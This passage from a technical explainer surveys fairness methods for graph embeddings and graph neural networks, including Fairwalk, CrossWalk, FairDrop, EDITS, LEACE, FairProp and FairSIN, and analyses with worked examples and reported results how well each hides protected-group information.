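Grad2Fair changes which mistakes training corrects most strongly. It does not try to make the groups less separable, so the embeddings may reveal as much about the group as before. Zhu and colleagues also propose a bias score that needs no labels, based on the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of these reactions. On three families of artificial graphs, the score correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias they had built in. But two peaks can also come from a division unrelated to the protected attribute, so a developer still needs a test set in which people's gender is known to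 find out whether a model treats men and women differently.

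## Can changing the graph or the random walks make groups less separable?

Homophily causes node embeddings to encode group membership, so a developer can try to hide the groups by changing the graph or the random walks on it. PFR-AX rebuilds the whole graph. Other methods steer random walks across group boundaries, drop some edges within groups, or edit the edges until the two groups have similar connections. All of these methods require each node's group label.

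### Fairwalk: choosing the group before the neighbour

Rahman, Surma and colleagues, in *Fairwalk* (2019), modified node2vec, which learns embeddings from random walks much as DeepWalk does but has two extra settings that control how the walks explore the graph. An ordinary walk picks the next node at random from all the neighbours. Fairwalk first picks one of the groups present among the neighbours, each with equal probability, and then picks a neighbour from that group. For a node with four neighbours in its own group and one in the other, the probabilities are:

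| Next step | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four same-group neighbours | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| The neighbour from the other group | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Staying in the group | 4/5 | 1/2 |

In a graph with two groups where 80% of each node's neighbours belong to its own group, an ordinary walk would be in its starting group with probability 0.80 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. Under Fairwalk, the probability would be 0.50 after every step. Walks from both groups would then visit the same mix of groups, which should make the groups harder to separate, because nodes that appear near similar nodes in the walks get similar embeddings. But Fairwalk changes nothing at a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group, and a homophilous graph can have many such nodes.

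Rahman and colleagues used the embeddings to recommend friends to Instagram users in Los Angeles and London, and used software to estimate the users' gender and race from profile photos. They measured how much the recommendation rate varied between types of pair, such as two women or a woman and a man. Fairwalk reduced the variance of these rates by roughly 60% to 90%. Because variance is based on squared differences, a 60% reduction means the typical difference shrank by about 37%. Fairwalk's precision and recall were always lower than node2vec's.

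These results concern recommendations. Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, trained logistic regression probes on the embeddings and found that Fairwalk hid very little information about protected attributes. On a graph of American political blogs, the AUC for predicting a blog's political leaning was 0.97 with node2vec and 0.96 with Fairwalk. On a co-authorship network, the AUC for predicting an author's continent was 0.77 with both. On a Facebook graph, Fairwalk lowered the AUC for predicting gender from 0.64 to 0.61, but it also lowered the AUC for link prediction (predicting which nodes are connected) from 0.98 to 0.85.

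### CrossWalk: steering walks towards the boundary

Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, tried to solve the problem of nodes far from any other group. Their method first runs ordinary random walks from each node $u$ and records its closeness to other groups, $m(u)$, as the share of visited nodes that belong to them. In a graph without edge weights, the probability of stepping from $v$ to a neighbour $u$ is then

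$$P(v\to u)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v} m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in the same group}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v^c} m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c\end{cases}$$

Here $N_v$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours in its own group, $N_v^c$ is the set of those in group $c$, and $|R_v|$ is the number of other groups among $v$'s neighbours. If $v$ has neighbours both inside and outside its group, the walk leaves the group with probability $\alpha$. The walk always stays in the group if all of $v$'s neighbours belong to it.

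The exponent $p$ controls how strongly CrossWalk steers walks inside a group towards the group's boundary. Suppose a node has two neighbours, both in its own group, with closeness to the boundary of 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary walk moves to each half the time. CrossWalk moves to the one nearer the boundary 75% of the time at $p=1$ and 90% at $p=2$.

Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that a low $\alpha$ can make walks less likely to cross between groups, the opposite of the intended effect. CrossWalk makes crossing more likely only when $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the fraction of a node's neighbours that belong to other groups. For the node with four same-group neighbours and one other, $\alpha=0.5$ raises the probability of crossing from 20% to 50%, as Fairwalk does, but $\alpha=0.01$ lowers it to 1%.

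The same value of $\alpha$ can affect two groups differently, as it does in a graph that Khajehnejad and colleagues tested. The graph contains 344 students aged 20 and 97 aged 18 or 19, with 1,779 friendships between the groups. About 11% of the older students' friendships cross the age boundary, compared with 63% of the younger students'. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 therefore makes walks cross more often from older students and less often from younger ones. The groups should still become harder to separate, because walks from both then have the same chance of stepping to an older student. CrossWalk reduced the difference between the age groups in how accurately students' colleges were predicted, but Khajehnejad and colleagues did not use a probe to check whether the embeddings still revealed age.

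### The same settings can hide or expose a group

Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, using nine graphs of 2,504 to 49,222 users from the Pokec social network. Some graphs covered distant towns and others neighbouring city districts. Location was the protected attribute, and age was a control to check whether the embeddings remained useful. They tried 35 combinations of $\alpha$ and $p$, each with 25 combinations of node2vec's own settings. As the probe, they used label propagation, which spreads known labels to nearby embeddings, and gave it half the labels.

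With CrossWalk set to $\alpha=0.99$ and $p=15$, location was harder to predict from its embeddings than from ordinary node2vec embeddings. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $p=1$, it was easier, because the walks rarely left their starting group. Node2vec's own settings made little difference. A developer who uses CrossWalk for fairness but picks a low $\alpha$ may therefore publish embeddings that reveal more about people's groups than embeddings made without CrossWalk. Vetter and colleagues warn that someone could choose a low $\alpha$ on purpose to find members of a religious or sexual minority.

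With the setting that hid location, members of small groups became virtually impossible to identify, but members of larger groups remained easier to detect. Users from neighbouring places mixed well in the embeddings, but no combination of settings mixed users from distant towns. Vetter and colleagues suggest that these towns had too few friendships between them. Reweighting can make walks cross between groups more often only where links already exist.

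With the low-$\alpha$ setting, the probe's accuracy became more equal across locations. Vetter and colleagues also count this as a gain in fairness, but the probe was predicting the protected attribute itself, so the result only means that every group became about equally easy to identify. Both settings made age harder to predict, and no combination predicted it better than node2vec.

### FairDrop: removing edges within groups

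*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) works with random walks and with GNNs. It makes a new random copy of the graph for each pass through the training data or each batch of walks. The copy keeps each edge between groups with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and each edge within a group with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. At $\delta=0$, the method drops half of all edges regardless of group. The main tests used $\delta=0.25$, which keeps 75% of the edges between groups and 25% of those within them.

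At this setting, a graph with a homophily of 0.80 averages about 0.57 during training, while one with a homophily of 0.95, such as Pokec-z, still averages about 0.86. Raising $\delta$ to its maximum of 0.5 would remove every edge within a group, but that would not guarantee better mixing. If a GNN then averaged only over neighbours, women would get the average features of men and men would get those of women, so a probe could still separate the groups by learning the reversed pattern.

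Spinelli and colleagues compared FairDrop, applied to node2vec, with Fairwalk. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a neural network probe and the accuracy of a neural network that predicts links.

| Graph | Protected attribute | Chance level | Fairwalk: probe, links | FairDrop: probe, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Gender | 50% | 58.9%, 97.6% | 49.9%, 96.7% |
| Co-authors | Continent | 20% | 74.2%, 93.5% | 34.4%, 88.1% |
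| Cora-ML citations | Topic | 14% | 71.9%, 85.6% | 58.5%, 76.7% |
| Citeseer citations | Topic | 17% | 59.1%, 82.0% | 39.7%, 76.9% |
| PubMed citations | Topic | 33% | 67.5%, 88.1% | 54.1%, 79.3% |

FairDrop made the groups less separable on all five graphs, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance only on Facebook. Measured separability again depended heavily on the choice of probe. On the co-authorship network, a random forest identified the continent from Fairwalk's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 20.8%, close to chance, while the neural network reached 74.2%.

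The table has no column for unmodified node2vec, so it does not show how much accuracy FairDrop loses in total. On the co-authorship network, Laclau and colleagues found no difference between node2vec and Fairwalk, which suggests that FairDrop loses about five points of accuracy there. On Facebook, they measured a sharp loss with Fairwalk, but Spinelli and colleagues found that it predicted links almost perfectly, so the loss may come from the set-up that Laclau and colleagues used.

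Spinelli and colleagues also trained probes to predict the groups of two connected nodes from both nodes' embeddings. On Facebook, the neural network's balanced accuracy was 99.0%, although it had been at chance on single embeddings. The probe may have memorised each user's gender, in which case the result doesn't show that pairs reveal it. The average user in this graph has 44 friends, so if the researchers split the edges at random, nearly every user in the test set also appeared in the training set. Splitting the data by user would rule out memorisation.

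FairDrop is also fast. On the co-authorship network, it took 50 seconds, compared with about 280 seconds for Fairwalk and 33 minutes for Buyl and De Bie's DeBayes.

### Repairing the graph with optimal transport

Laclau and colleagues proposed a method that edits the graph once, before any embedding. Each row of the adjacency matrix lists one node's connections, so if women's and men's rows have the same distribution, the rows no longer reveal gender. The method brings them together in three steps:

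1. Compute the distance between every woman's row and every man's row.
2. Match the women to the men so that the total distance is as small as possible. If the groups differ in size, a person can be matched partly to several others. This matching is called an optimal transport plan.
3. Replace each row with a weighted average of itself and its match.

With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the two groups' shares of the nodes, a row $a$ from group 0 matched to a row $b$ from group 1 becomes

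$$\tilde a=\pi_0\,a+\pi_1\,b$$

and $b$ becomes the same row. If the groups are equally large and only one of the two people knows a certain colleague, both end up with an edge of weight 1/2 to that colleague. Any embedding method that accepts edge weights can then use the repaired graph.

Laclau and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that adds random edges between the groups. All the results below use node2vec and a logistic regression probe.

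| Graph | Original: probe AUC, link AUC | Optimal transport | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.97, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.63, 0.53 |
| Facebook | 0.64, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.56, 0.49 |
| Co-authors | 0.77, 0.98 | 0.58, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.54 |

Random edges hid the groups about as well as the repair did, or better, but they reduced link prediction almost to chance. The repair kept more of the useful structure, although it lowered link AUC by 20 points on the co-authorship network. Laclau and colleagues think the matching was worse there because the groups differed in size.

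A second version adds a penalty that keeps people with similar connections similar after the repair. On the political blogs, it kept nearly all of the link AUC (0.73), but the probe's AUC was still 0.94.

On the co-authorship network, switching to another embedding method made groups less separable than repairing the graph did. Conditional network embedding, the model that DeBayes extends, had a probe AUC of 0.55 and a link AUC of 0.98 on the original graph. However, the probe was linear, so it may have missed group information that a nonlinear probe would find. Spinelli and colleagues found that logistic regression was at chance on DeBayes embeddings of this network, while a neural network had a balanced accuracy of 63.9%.

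A later method, DyadicOT, also uses optimal transport to align the groups before link prediction. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* that DyadicOT was fairer than competing methods on two graphs.

### EDITS: changing features and edges together

The methods so far leave the node features alone. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, change both features and edges, using the Wasserstein distance between the groups as a guide. They measure this distance separately for each feature and take the average, once on the original features and once after spreading them along the edges with the matrix

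$$M_H=\beta_1P+\beta_2P^2+\dots+\beta_HP^H$$

where $P$ is an average of the normalised adjacency matrix and the identity matrix, and the weights $\beta_h$ usually shrink with distance. The second measurement shows how different the groups look after message passing. EDITS reduces both distances by repeating these steps:

1. Train a small neural network to estimate the distance between the groups, for each feature before and after propagation.
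2. Give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to reduce the distance while keeping the features close to the originals.
3. Adjust the edge weights in the same way.

At the end, it sets the features with the smallest weights to zero, then adds or deletes the edges whose weights have changed most. Any GNN can train on the modified data. The table shows results for a GCN on four of the six real graphs. The AUC is for the prediction task, such as predicting credit risk.

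| Graph | Distance in features | Distance after propagation | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | −62% | −66% | 43.1% → 2.0% | 74.5% → 71.0% |
| Credit card clients | −77% | −47% | 12.9% → 9.1% | 73.6% → 70.2% |
| Defendants on bail | −59% | −53% | 7.9% → 5.4% | 86.9% → 86.0% |
| Pokec-z | −23% | −10% | 5.7% → 2.7% | 67.8% → 67.4% |

The demographic parity gap narrowed on every graph, but not in proportion to the fall in the distances. On the credit card graph, the distance in features fell by 77% and the gap by only 29%. On Pokec-z, the distance fell by 23% and the gap by about half. The distances are therefore a poor guide to how much fairer the predictions will be.

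These distances are also an incomplete measure of separability. Combinations of features can still distinguish the groups when the distance is zero for every feature, although Dong and colleagues write that nothing is left to distinguish them. Suppose every man owns both a car and a home or neither, every woman owns exactly one of them, and half of each gender owns a car. Half of each gender then owns a home too, so both distances are zero, yet the two features together reveal everyone's gender. Giving a feature a small weight also shrinks the distance, as it does the difference of means, without removing any information. Dong and colleagues did not train probes, so their results do not show how well EDITS hides the groups.

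### What the features still reveal

Changing the edges cannot remove what a person's own features reveal about their group, because a GNN uses those features too. If the lender deleted every edge between the six loan applicants, the loan amount alone would still be enough to classify five of them correctly by gender.

A well-mixed graph can dilute this information. In one of Dong and colleagues' synthetic tests, each feature averaged 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, with a standard deviation of 1, and edges did not depend on gender. Propagation brought the groups closer together. With one such feature, the best cut-off identifies gender with 93% accuracy before averaging. Accuracy falls to about 70% after a plain average over the node and two random neighbours, and would be about 55% with 44 neighbours. But averaging also dilutes a person's other features, including any that predict repayment.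 If the GNN keeps each node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, a probe can still reach 93%.

Correcting only the features is not enough either. Dong and colleagues gave men and women the same distribution of features, but placed men with high values in one tightly connected community and women with low values in another. After propagation, the two groups' features differed. On two synthetic and two real graphs, correcting only the edges narrowed the parity gap in a GCN's predictions more than correcting only the features did.

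Spinelli and colleagues trained GCNs to predict citations from the existing edges and the words in each paper's abstract, then measured how much more often the model predicted links within a topic than between topics. On Cora-ML, this difference was 53.5 percentage points without FairDrop and 52.9 with it. On Citeseer, it was 42.6 in both cases. A paper's topic can be predicted from the words in its abstract, so changing the edges could hardly hide it. *Fair graph representation learning* (Franco, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a similar edge dropout with a learned transformation of the features.

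*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) ranked Fairwalk and CrossWalk among the best methods for fair predictions, and attributed this partly to the fact that they do not use node features. Ignoring node features may therefore contribute as much to their good results as changing the random walks does.

### Why breaking same-group edges costs accuracy

Edges help prediction when connected people tend to have the same label. If edges within groups best predict the label, weakening them removes useful information. Suppose a neighbour in the same group has a 90% chance of sharing a person's label, and a neighbour in the other group has a 50% chance. For the node with four same-group neighbours and one other, the next step of an ordinary walk reaches someone with the same label 82% of the time, compared with 70% under Fairwalk. If both kinds of neighbour were equally likely to share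 the label, Fairwalk would not change the figure.

FairDrop's results follow this pattern. Its link accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower than Fairwalk's on the three citation graphs, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic. It was only 0.9 points lower on Facebook, where friendships depend little on gender. When Spinelli and colleagues varied $\delta$ on Facebook, stronger dropout both improved link prediction and hid gender better. In GNNs trained on Citeseer, values of $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.3 made predictions fairer without reducing the link AUC, but higher values reduced it substantially.

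The method with the lowest probe score is not necessarily the best, because destroying useful structure also hides the groups. Chen and colleagues found another example when they compared FairNeigh, which builds a fairer neighbourhood for each node, with competing methods. One of these had a lower representation bias than FairNeigh but lost almost 10% in accuracy.

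## Can group information be subtracted from the embeddings directly?

Changing the graph leaves any group information in a person's own features intact, and the developer has to retrain the model. The developer can instead edit the embeddings, either after training or between the layers of a GNN. The simplest edit shifts the groups' embeddings so that their averages are the same.

### Subtracting the group means

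Suppose eight applicants have embeddings with two coordinates. The women's embeddings lie around the point (1, 1), and the men's lie around (5, 5) with twice the spread. The edit subtracts each group's mean from the embeddings of its members.

| Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (7, 5) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (3, 5) | (−2, 0) |
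| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (5, 7) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (5, 3) | (0, −2) |

Before the edit, a straight line separates the groups. Afterwards, a logistic regression can do no better than assign everyone a 50% probability of being a man, because any slope that raises the probability for men on one side lowers it for men on the opposite side. But every woman is now at distance 1 from the origin and every man at distance 2, so a probe that uses this distance classifies all eight people correctly.

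Some straight lines can still partly separate the groups too. The rule "the coordinates add up to more than 1.5" picks out two of the four men and none of the women, a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A lender who approved applicants by this rule would have a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points. Equal group means therefore do not close the parity gap, even for a linear classifier, once the classifier applies a cut-off.

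### The theorem behind linear removal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal group means are exactly the condition under which linear predictors of the group learn nothing. A linear predictor gives each embedding $z$ a score $b+w\cdot z$. The theorem covers every convex loss, a class that includes the losses of logistic and least-squares regression. For such a loss $\mathcal{L}$, replacing the scores within a group by their average can only lower the expected loss. If the group means are equal, it follows that

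$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+w\cdot z,\,s)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+w\cdot\mathbb{E}[z\mid s],\,s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+w\cdot\mathbb{E}[z],\,s)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same score, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than any constant guess. The theorem is about average loss, not the number of correct guesses, so it does not rule out the cut-off rule in the example.

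LEACE is also the name of their method, which equalises the means while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average:

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}PW\big(z-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the group, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the method removes a single direction. The formula is the same for everyone, so the developer needs group labels only to fit it, whereas subtracting each group's mean requires a label for every person whose embedding is changed.

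Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using text embeddings from the language model BERT. They removed gender and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the reduction. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover true positive rates.

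### When the group is related to the task

Equalising the means causes further problems when the groups have different base rates. Take the lender's applicants again, of whom 70% of the men and 60% of the women are good risks, and suppose the embedding is a single number: 1 for a good risk and 0 for a bad one. Subtracting the group means gives four values:

| | Good risk | Bad risk |
|---|---|---|
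| Men | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Both groups now average zero, but each value occurs in only one group, so a nonlinear probe can identify everyone's gender. The best possible probe on the original embeddings had a balanced accuracy of only 0.55. Because the subtraction depends on gender, it has added information about gender to the embeddings. It has not improved fairness either, since a lender who approves everyone above zero still approves 70% of the men and 60% of the women.

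LEACE cannot add group information, because it applies the same formula to every embedding. In this example, however, it would remove the embedding's only coordinate, and therefore all information about credit risk.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear removal always faces this choice when the group and the task are associated. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average embeddings of good and bad risks. Suppose these averages are the same for men and women, so that a linear probe cannot detect gender among people with the same outcome. With base rates $\pi_M$ and $\pi_W$, the difference between the group means is then

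$$\mathbb{E}[z\mid \text{men}]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid \text{women}]=(\pi_M-\pi_W)(m_1-m_0)$$

If the base rates differ, the group means can be equal only when $m_1=m_0$, and then the embeddings contain no linear signal about the outcome. Equalising the group means either removes that signal or leaves gender linearly detectable among people with the same outcome. In the example, subtracting the group means leaves gender detectable, while LEACE removes the signal.

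He et al. tested this on image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. After LEACE, the protected attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label in all four models. An ordinary probe, which ignores the task label, missed more of this leakage when the two attributes were more strongly associated. He et al. also warn against testing LEACE on the data used to fit it, because a linear probe trained and scored on those data has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction. That score doesn't measure how well a probe could detect the attribute in new people.

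Their alternative equalises the group means separately for each task label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. It recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed about as low as with LEACE. But by design, the method keeps whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube, so it would leave a parity gap for a lender whose base rates differ between groups.

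### Removing nonlinear information

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that removing an attribute so thoroughly that no nonlinear probe can recover it will damage the embeddings, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embeddings could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and the developer would be unable to find it in order to remove it.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested how far removal can go in practice. Their method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ people, its estimate is

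$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between embeddings, $L$ those between group labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. With suitable kernels, the true value is zero exactly when embedding and group are independent. For two groups, HSIC is proportional to the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, so it depends on the kernel in the same way.

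Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between the embeddings and the group, while keeping the embeddings dependent on the original data and, where available, the task labels. It then selects functions of the new embeddings that do not correlate with the group and that make the remaining task information easier to use.

Akbari and colleagues applied several nonlinear probes to text embeddings and reported the accuracy of the most accurate one. The best earlier methods left the probe 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on embeddings from a BERT model that they had fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on embeddings from an unmodified BERT, without task labels. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance in both settings.

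The loss in accuracy depended on the data and on how the model represented them, though none of these tests used graphs. Obliviator removed race from embeddings of tweets with little loss in predicting sentiment when it could use the sentiment labels, but the loss was more noticeable without them. The loss also grew when Akbari and colleagues resampled the data so that race and sentiment were more strongly associated. On the biographies, embeddings from a DeepSeek language model lost less accuracy than BERT's.

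*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise finds that earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees. It proposes an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute, together with a decoder that rebuilds the original embedding from this output and the attribute. If both conditions hold, no nonlinear probe can recover the attribute, and the output keeps the rest of the information. As with adversarial training, a developer still has to check whether training achieved independence.

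### Equalising means inside a graph model

MONET, which Palowitch and Perozzi proposed in 2019, builds linear removal into the training of graph embeddings. It learns one set of embeddings from recorded attributes, called metadata, and another from the graph's edges. With the metadata embeddings as the matrix $A$ and the edge-based embeddings as $Z$, each training step uses the projection

$$Z^{\perp}=Z-AA^{+}Z$$

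which makes the two sets orthogonal. If $A$ represents the group labels fully, this sets every group's mean to zero. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear predictor can then learn nothing about the group from $Z^{\perp}$, but groups with different spreads remain separable to a nonlinear probe.

FairProp, by Kariotakis and Konar, equalises the means inside a GNN called APPNP. This network first turns each node's own features into a vector and then repeatedly averages the vectors along the edges. FairProp adds a correction after every round of averaging. It subtracts the mean $\bar h_{s}$ of the node's group and adds the overall mean $\bar h$:

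$$h_v^{*}=h_v+\bar h-\bar h_{s}$$

Correcting only once, after the last round, would also equalise the means, but it would shift every node in a group by the same amount, and the smaller group by more. With 40 people in one group and 240 in the other, the minority would move six times as far. Kariotakis and Konar object that the minority would bear most of the loss in accuracy. When the correction follows every round, its effect spreads along the edges, so nodes with many neighbours in the other group move less than nodes surrounded by their own group.

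The table shows their node classification results, averaged over 20 runs. The protected attribute was age for the credit card clients, race for the defendants and gender for Pokec. The table also includes their results for FairSAD, which the next part of this section covers.

| Graph | APPNP: accuracy, parity gap | FairProp: accuracy, parity gap | FairSAD: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
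| Credit card clients | 80.9%, 3.5% | 80.8%, 0.4% | 78.1%, 0.4% |
| Defendants (re-offending) | 67.1%, 18.4% | 66.8%, 3.5% | 63.4%, 10.0% |
| Pokec-z | 67.6%, 5.2% | 67.2%, 0.7% | no result |
| Pokec-n | 67.7%, 6.6% | 67.3%, 0.2% | no result |

FairProp made the parity gap 5 to 33 times smaller, and mean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. But Kariotakis and Konar did not train a probe on the embeddings. Because the correction depends on each node's group, it could make the groups easier for a nonlinear probe to separate, as subtracting the means did for the good and bad risks.

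For node classification, the vectors that FairProp corrects have only one entry per class, so they are closer to predictions than to general-purpose embeddings. Equalising their means across groups resembles the covariance penalty in FairGNN. FairProp needs everyone's group label even when it makes predictions, and in effect it adjusts men's and women's scores differently.

Kariotakis and Konar's theory does not guarantee the small gaps either. For two classes, they bound the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ by

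$$|\bar p_0-\bar p_1|\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(\lVert W\rVert\,\delta+2\max_k\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(WC_kW^\top)}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the group means, $C_k$ is the covariance within group $k$, and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer. FairProp sets $\delta$ to zero, but the second term remains. If each of the two class scores has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the right-hand side is 1, which allows any gap. The bound also concerns average probabilities, not approval rates.

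One attempt to shrink the remaining term in link prediction penalised the variance within groups. The gap fell to zero only when the penalty was so strong that the model could no longer predict links well. This is expected, since removing all variation within groups whose means are equal puts every node at the same point.

When the task is to predict a number such as a credit score, the prediction is a linear function of the final embedding, so equal group means give exactly equal average predictions. On the German credit graph, FairProp reduced the difference between men's and women's average predictions from 0.089 to zero, but the mean absolute error rose from 0.404 to 0.481. Allowing a small difference between the means lowered the error to 0.448.

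### Giving the group to another part of the model

Removing group information can also remove information useful for the task, so some methods instead give group membership to another part of the model. The embeddings then need to encode less group information.

DeBayes, by Buyl and De Bie, does this with a prior, a first estimate of how likely each pair of nodes is to share an edge. For nodes $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ in the embedding, the model is

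$$\frac{P(\text{edge})}{P(\text{no edge})}=\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\mathcal N(d_{ij};\sigma_1)}{\mathcal N(d_{ij};\sigma_2)},\qquad \sigma_1<\sigma_2$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the prior probability and $\mathcal N(d;\sigma)$ is a half-normal density with spread $\sigma$. The last factor is larger for pairs that are closer together. Suppose 2% of pairs within a group are connected but only 0.5% of pairs across two equally large groups. A prior that knows only the average of about 1.25% is too low within groups, so the embedding has to place members of the same group closer together, raising their odds of an edge by a factor of 1.6. If the prior already contains both rates, the distances only need to explain the remaining structure.

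After training, Buyl and De Bie combine the embeddings with a prior that leaves out the group, so the group rates do not return in the predictions. But the training does not prevent the embeddings from containing group information, and the neural network probe detected some on the co-authorship network.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, apply a similar idea to GNNs. An information bottleneck limits how much an embedding retains about its input while keeping what the task needs. Their method, FairMIB, starts from the following objective, shown here for a single input $G$:

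$$\min\ I(s;z)+I(G;z\mid s,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(y;z\mid s)\ge r$$

The first term is the information about the group, and the second is the information that helps with neither the group nor the task. The constraint requires the embedding to say enough about the outcome $y$ once the group is known. If $z$ depends only on $G$, the two terms add up to $I(G;z)-I(y;z\mid s)$. FairMIB can therefore train with a loss that contains no adversary:

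$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\text{views}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid G_{\text{view}})\,\Vert\,q(z)\big)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(y\mid z,s)\big]$$

The first part penalises each embedding distribution for differing from a standard normal distribution $q$, which limits the total information in the embedding. The second part rewards accurate predictions by a decoder that also receives the group, so the embedding does not need to contain it.

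The limit on total information gives only a weak guarantee about the group. Membership in one of two equally large groups is one bit of information, so an embedding that retains more than one bit about its input may still encode group membership completely.

FairMIB computes embeddings from three views of the graph: the features alone, the edges alone, and the features after they are spread along the edges. It also uses a loss term that pulls each node's three embeddings together. In a homophilous graph, both the features and the edges may reveal a node's group, and this term would then encourage the embeddings to keep that information.

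Before spreading the features, FairMIB divides each person's features by the estimated probability that someone with those features belongs to that person's group. If someone with certain features has an estimated 80% chance of being a woman, this multiplies a woman's features by 1.25 and those of a man with identical features by 5. This is meant to balance the groups' influence, but it can make two people with identical features distinguishable. Liu and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness than competing methods on five datasets, but these results are about predictions and do not establish that the groups are hard to separate.

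Zhu, Li, Zheng and Chen proposed FairSAD in 2024. It keeps group information in the embedding but confines it to a separate part. As Kariotakis and Konar describe it, FairSAD places the protected attribute in its own channel, a block of coordinates, and uses a learned mask to decorrelate that channel from the others. The objective is accurate prediction with little influence from the attribute. If a developer published all the channels, a probe could learn the group from the protected attribute's channel.

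In Kariotakis and Konar's tests, FairSAD matched FairProp's parity gap on the credit graph but was 2.7 points less accurate. The loss was larger in link prediction on the PubMed citation graph, where FairSAD's AUC was 0.743, compared with 0.957 for the unmodified APPNP, though its gap between predicted links within and across groups was only 0.001. The tests did not measure separability for FairSAD either.

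### Adding information from the other group

FairSIN, by Yang and colleagues, adds a correction to each node's features instead of filtering them. A small neural network $g$ learns to predict the average features of a node's neighbours in the other group from the node's own features. FairSIN then computes

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\delta\, g(x_i)$$

If a feature averages −1 for women and +1 for men, and neighbours from the other group are typical of that group, the correction multiplies both group means by $1-\delta$. The means are half as far apart at $\delta=0.5$ and coincide at $\delta=1$. At $\delta=2$ they have swapped places and are as far apart as at the start, so too large a correction makes the groups separable again.

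The neural network is necessary because many nodes have no neighbours in the other group. On Pokec-n, users have 16.5 neighbours on average, of whom 0.7 live in the other region. Two simpler versions of FairSIN change the data before training. One increases the weight of edges between groups, and the other corrects only the input features. The full version corrects the vectors at every GNN layer and adds an adversary. The table gives results for a GCN, averaged over five runs.

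| Version | Defendants on bail: accuracy, parity gap | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 87.6%, 6.9% | 68.6%, 3.8% | 66.8%, 4.0% |
| Adversary only | 87.3%, 5.9% | 68.4%, 2.5% | 65.9%, 2.0% |
| Correction only | 87.4%, 5.7% | 68.7%, 2.2% | 66.4%, 2.7% |
| Both | 87.7%, 4.6% | 69.3%, 0.6% | 67.8%, 1.5% |

The full version had the smallest gap on all three graphs and did not reduce average accuracy. Yang and colleagues consider the correction the most important part, but on Pokec-z the adversary alone narrowed the gap more than the correction did. The differences between the two parts' effects are smaller than the variation between runs.

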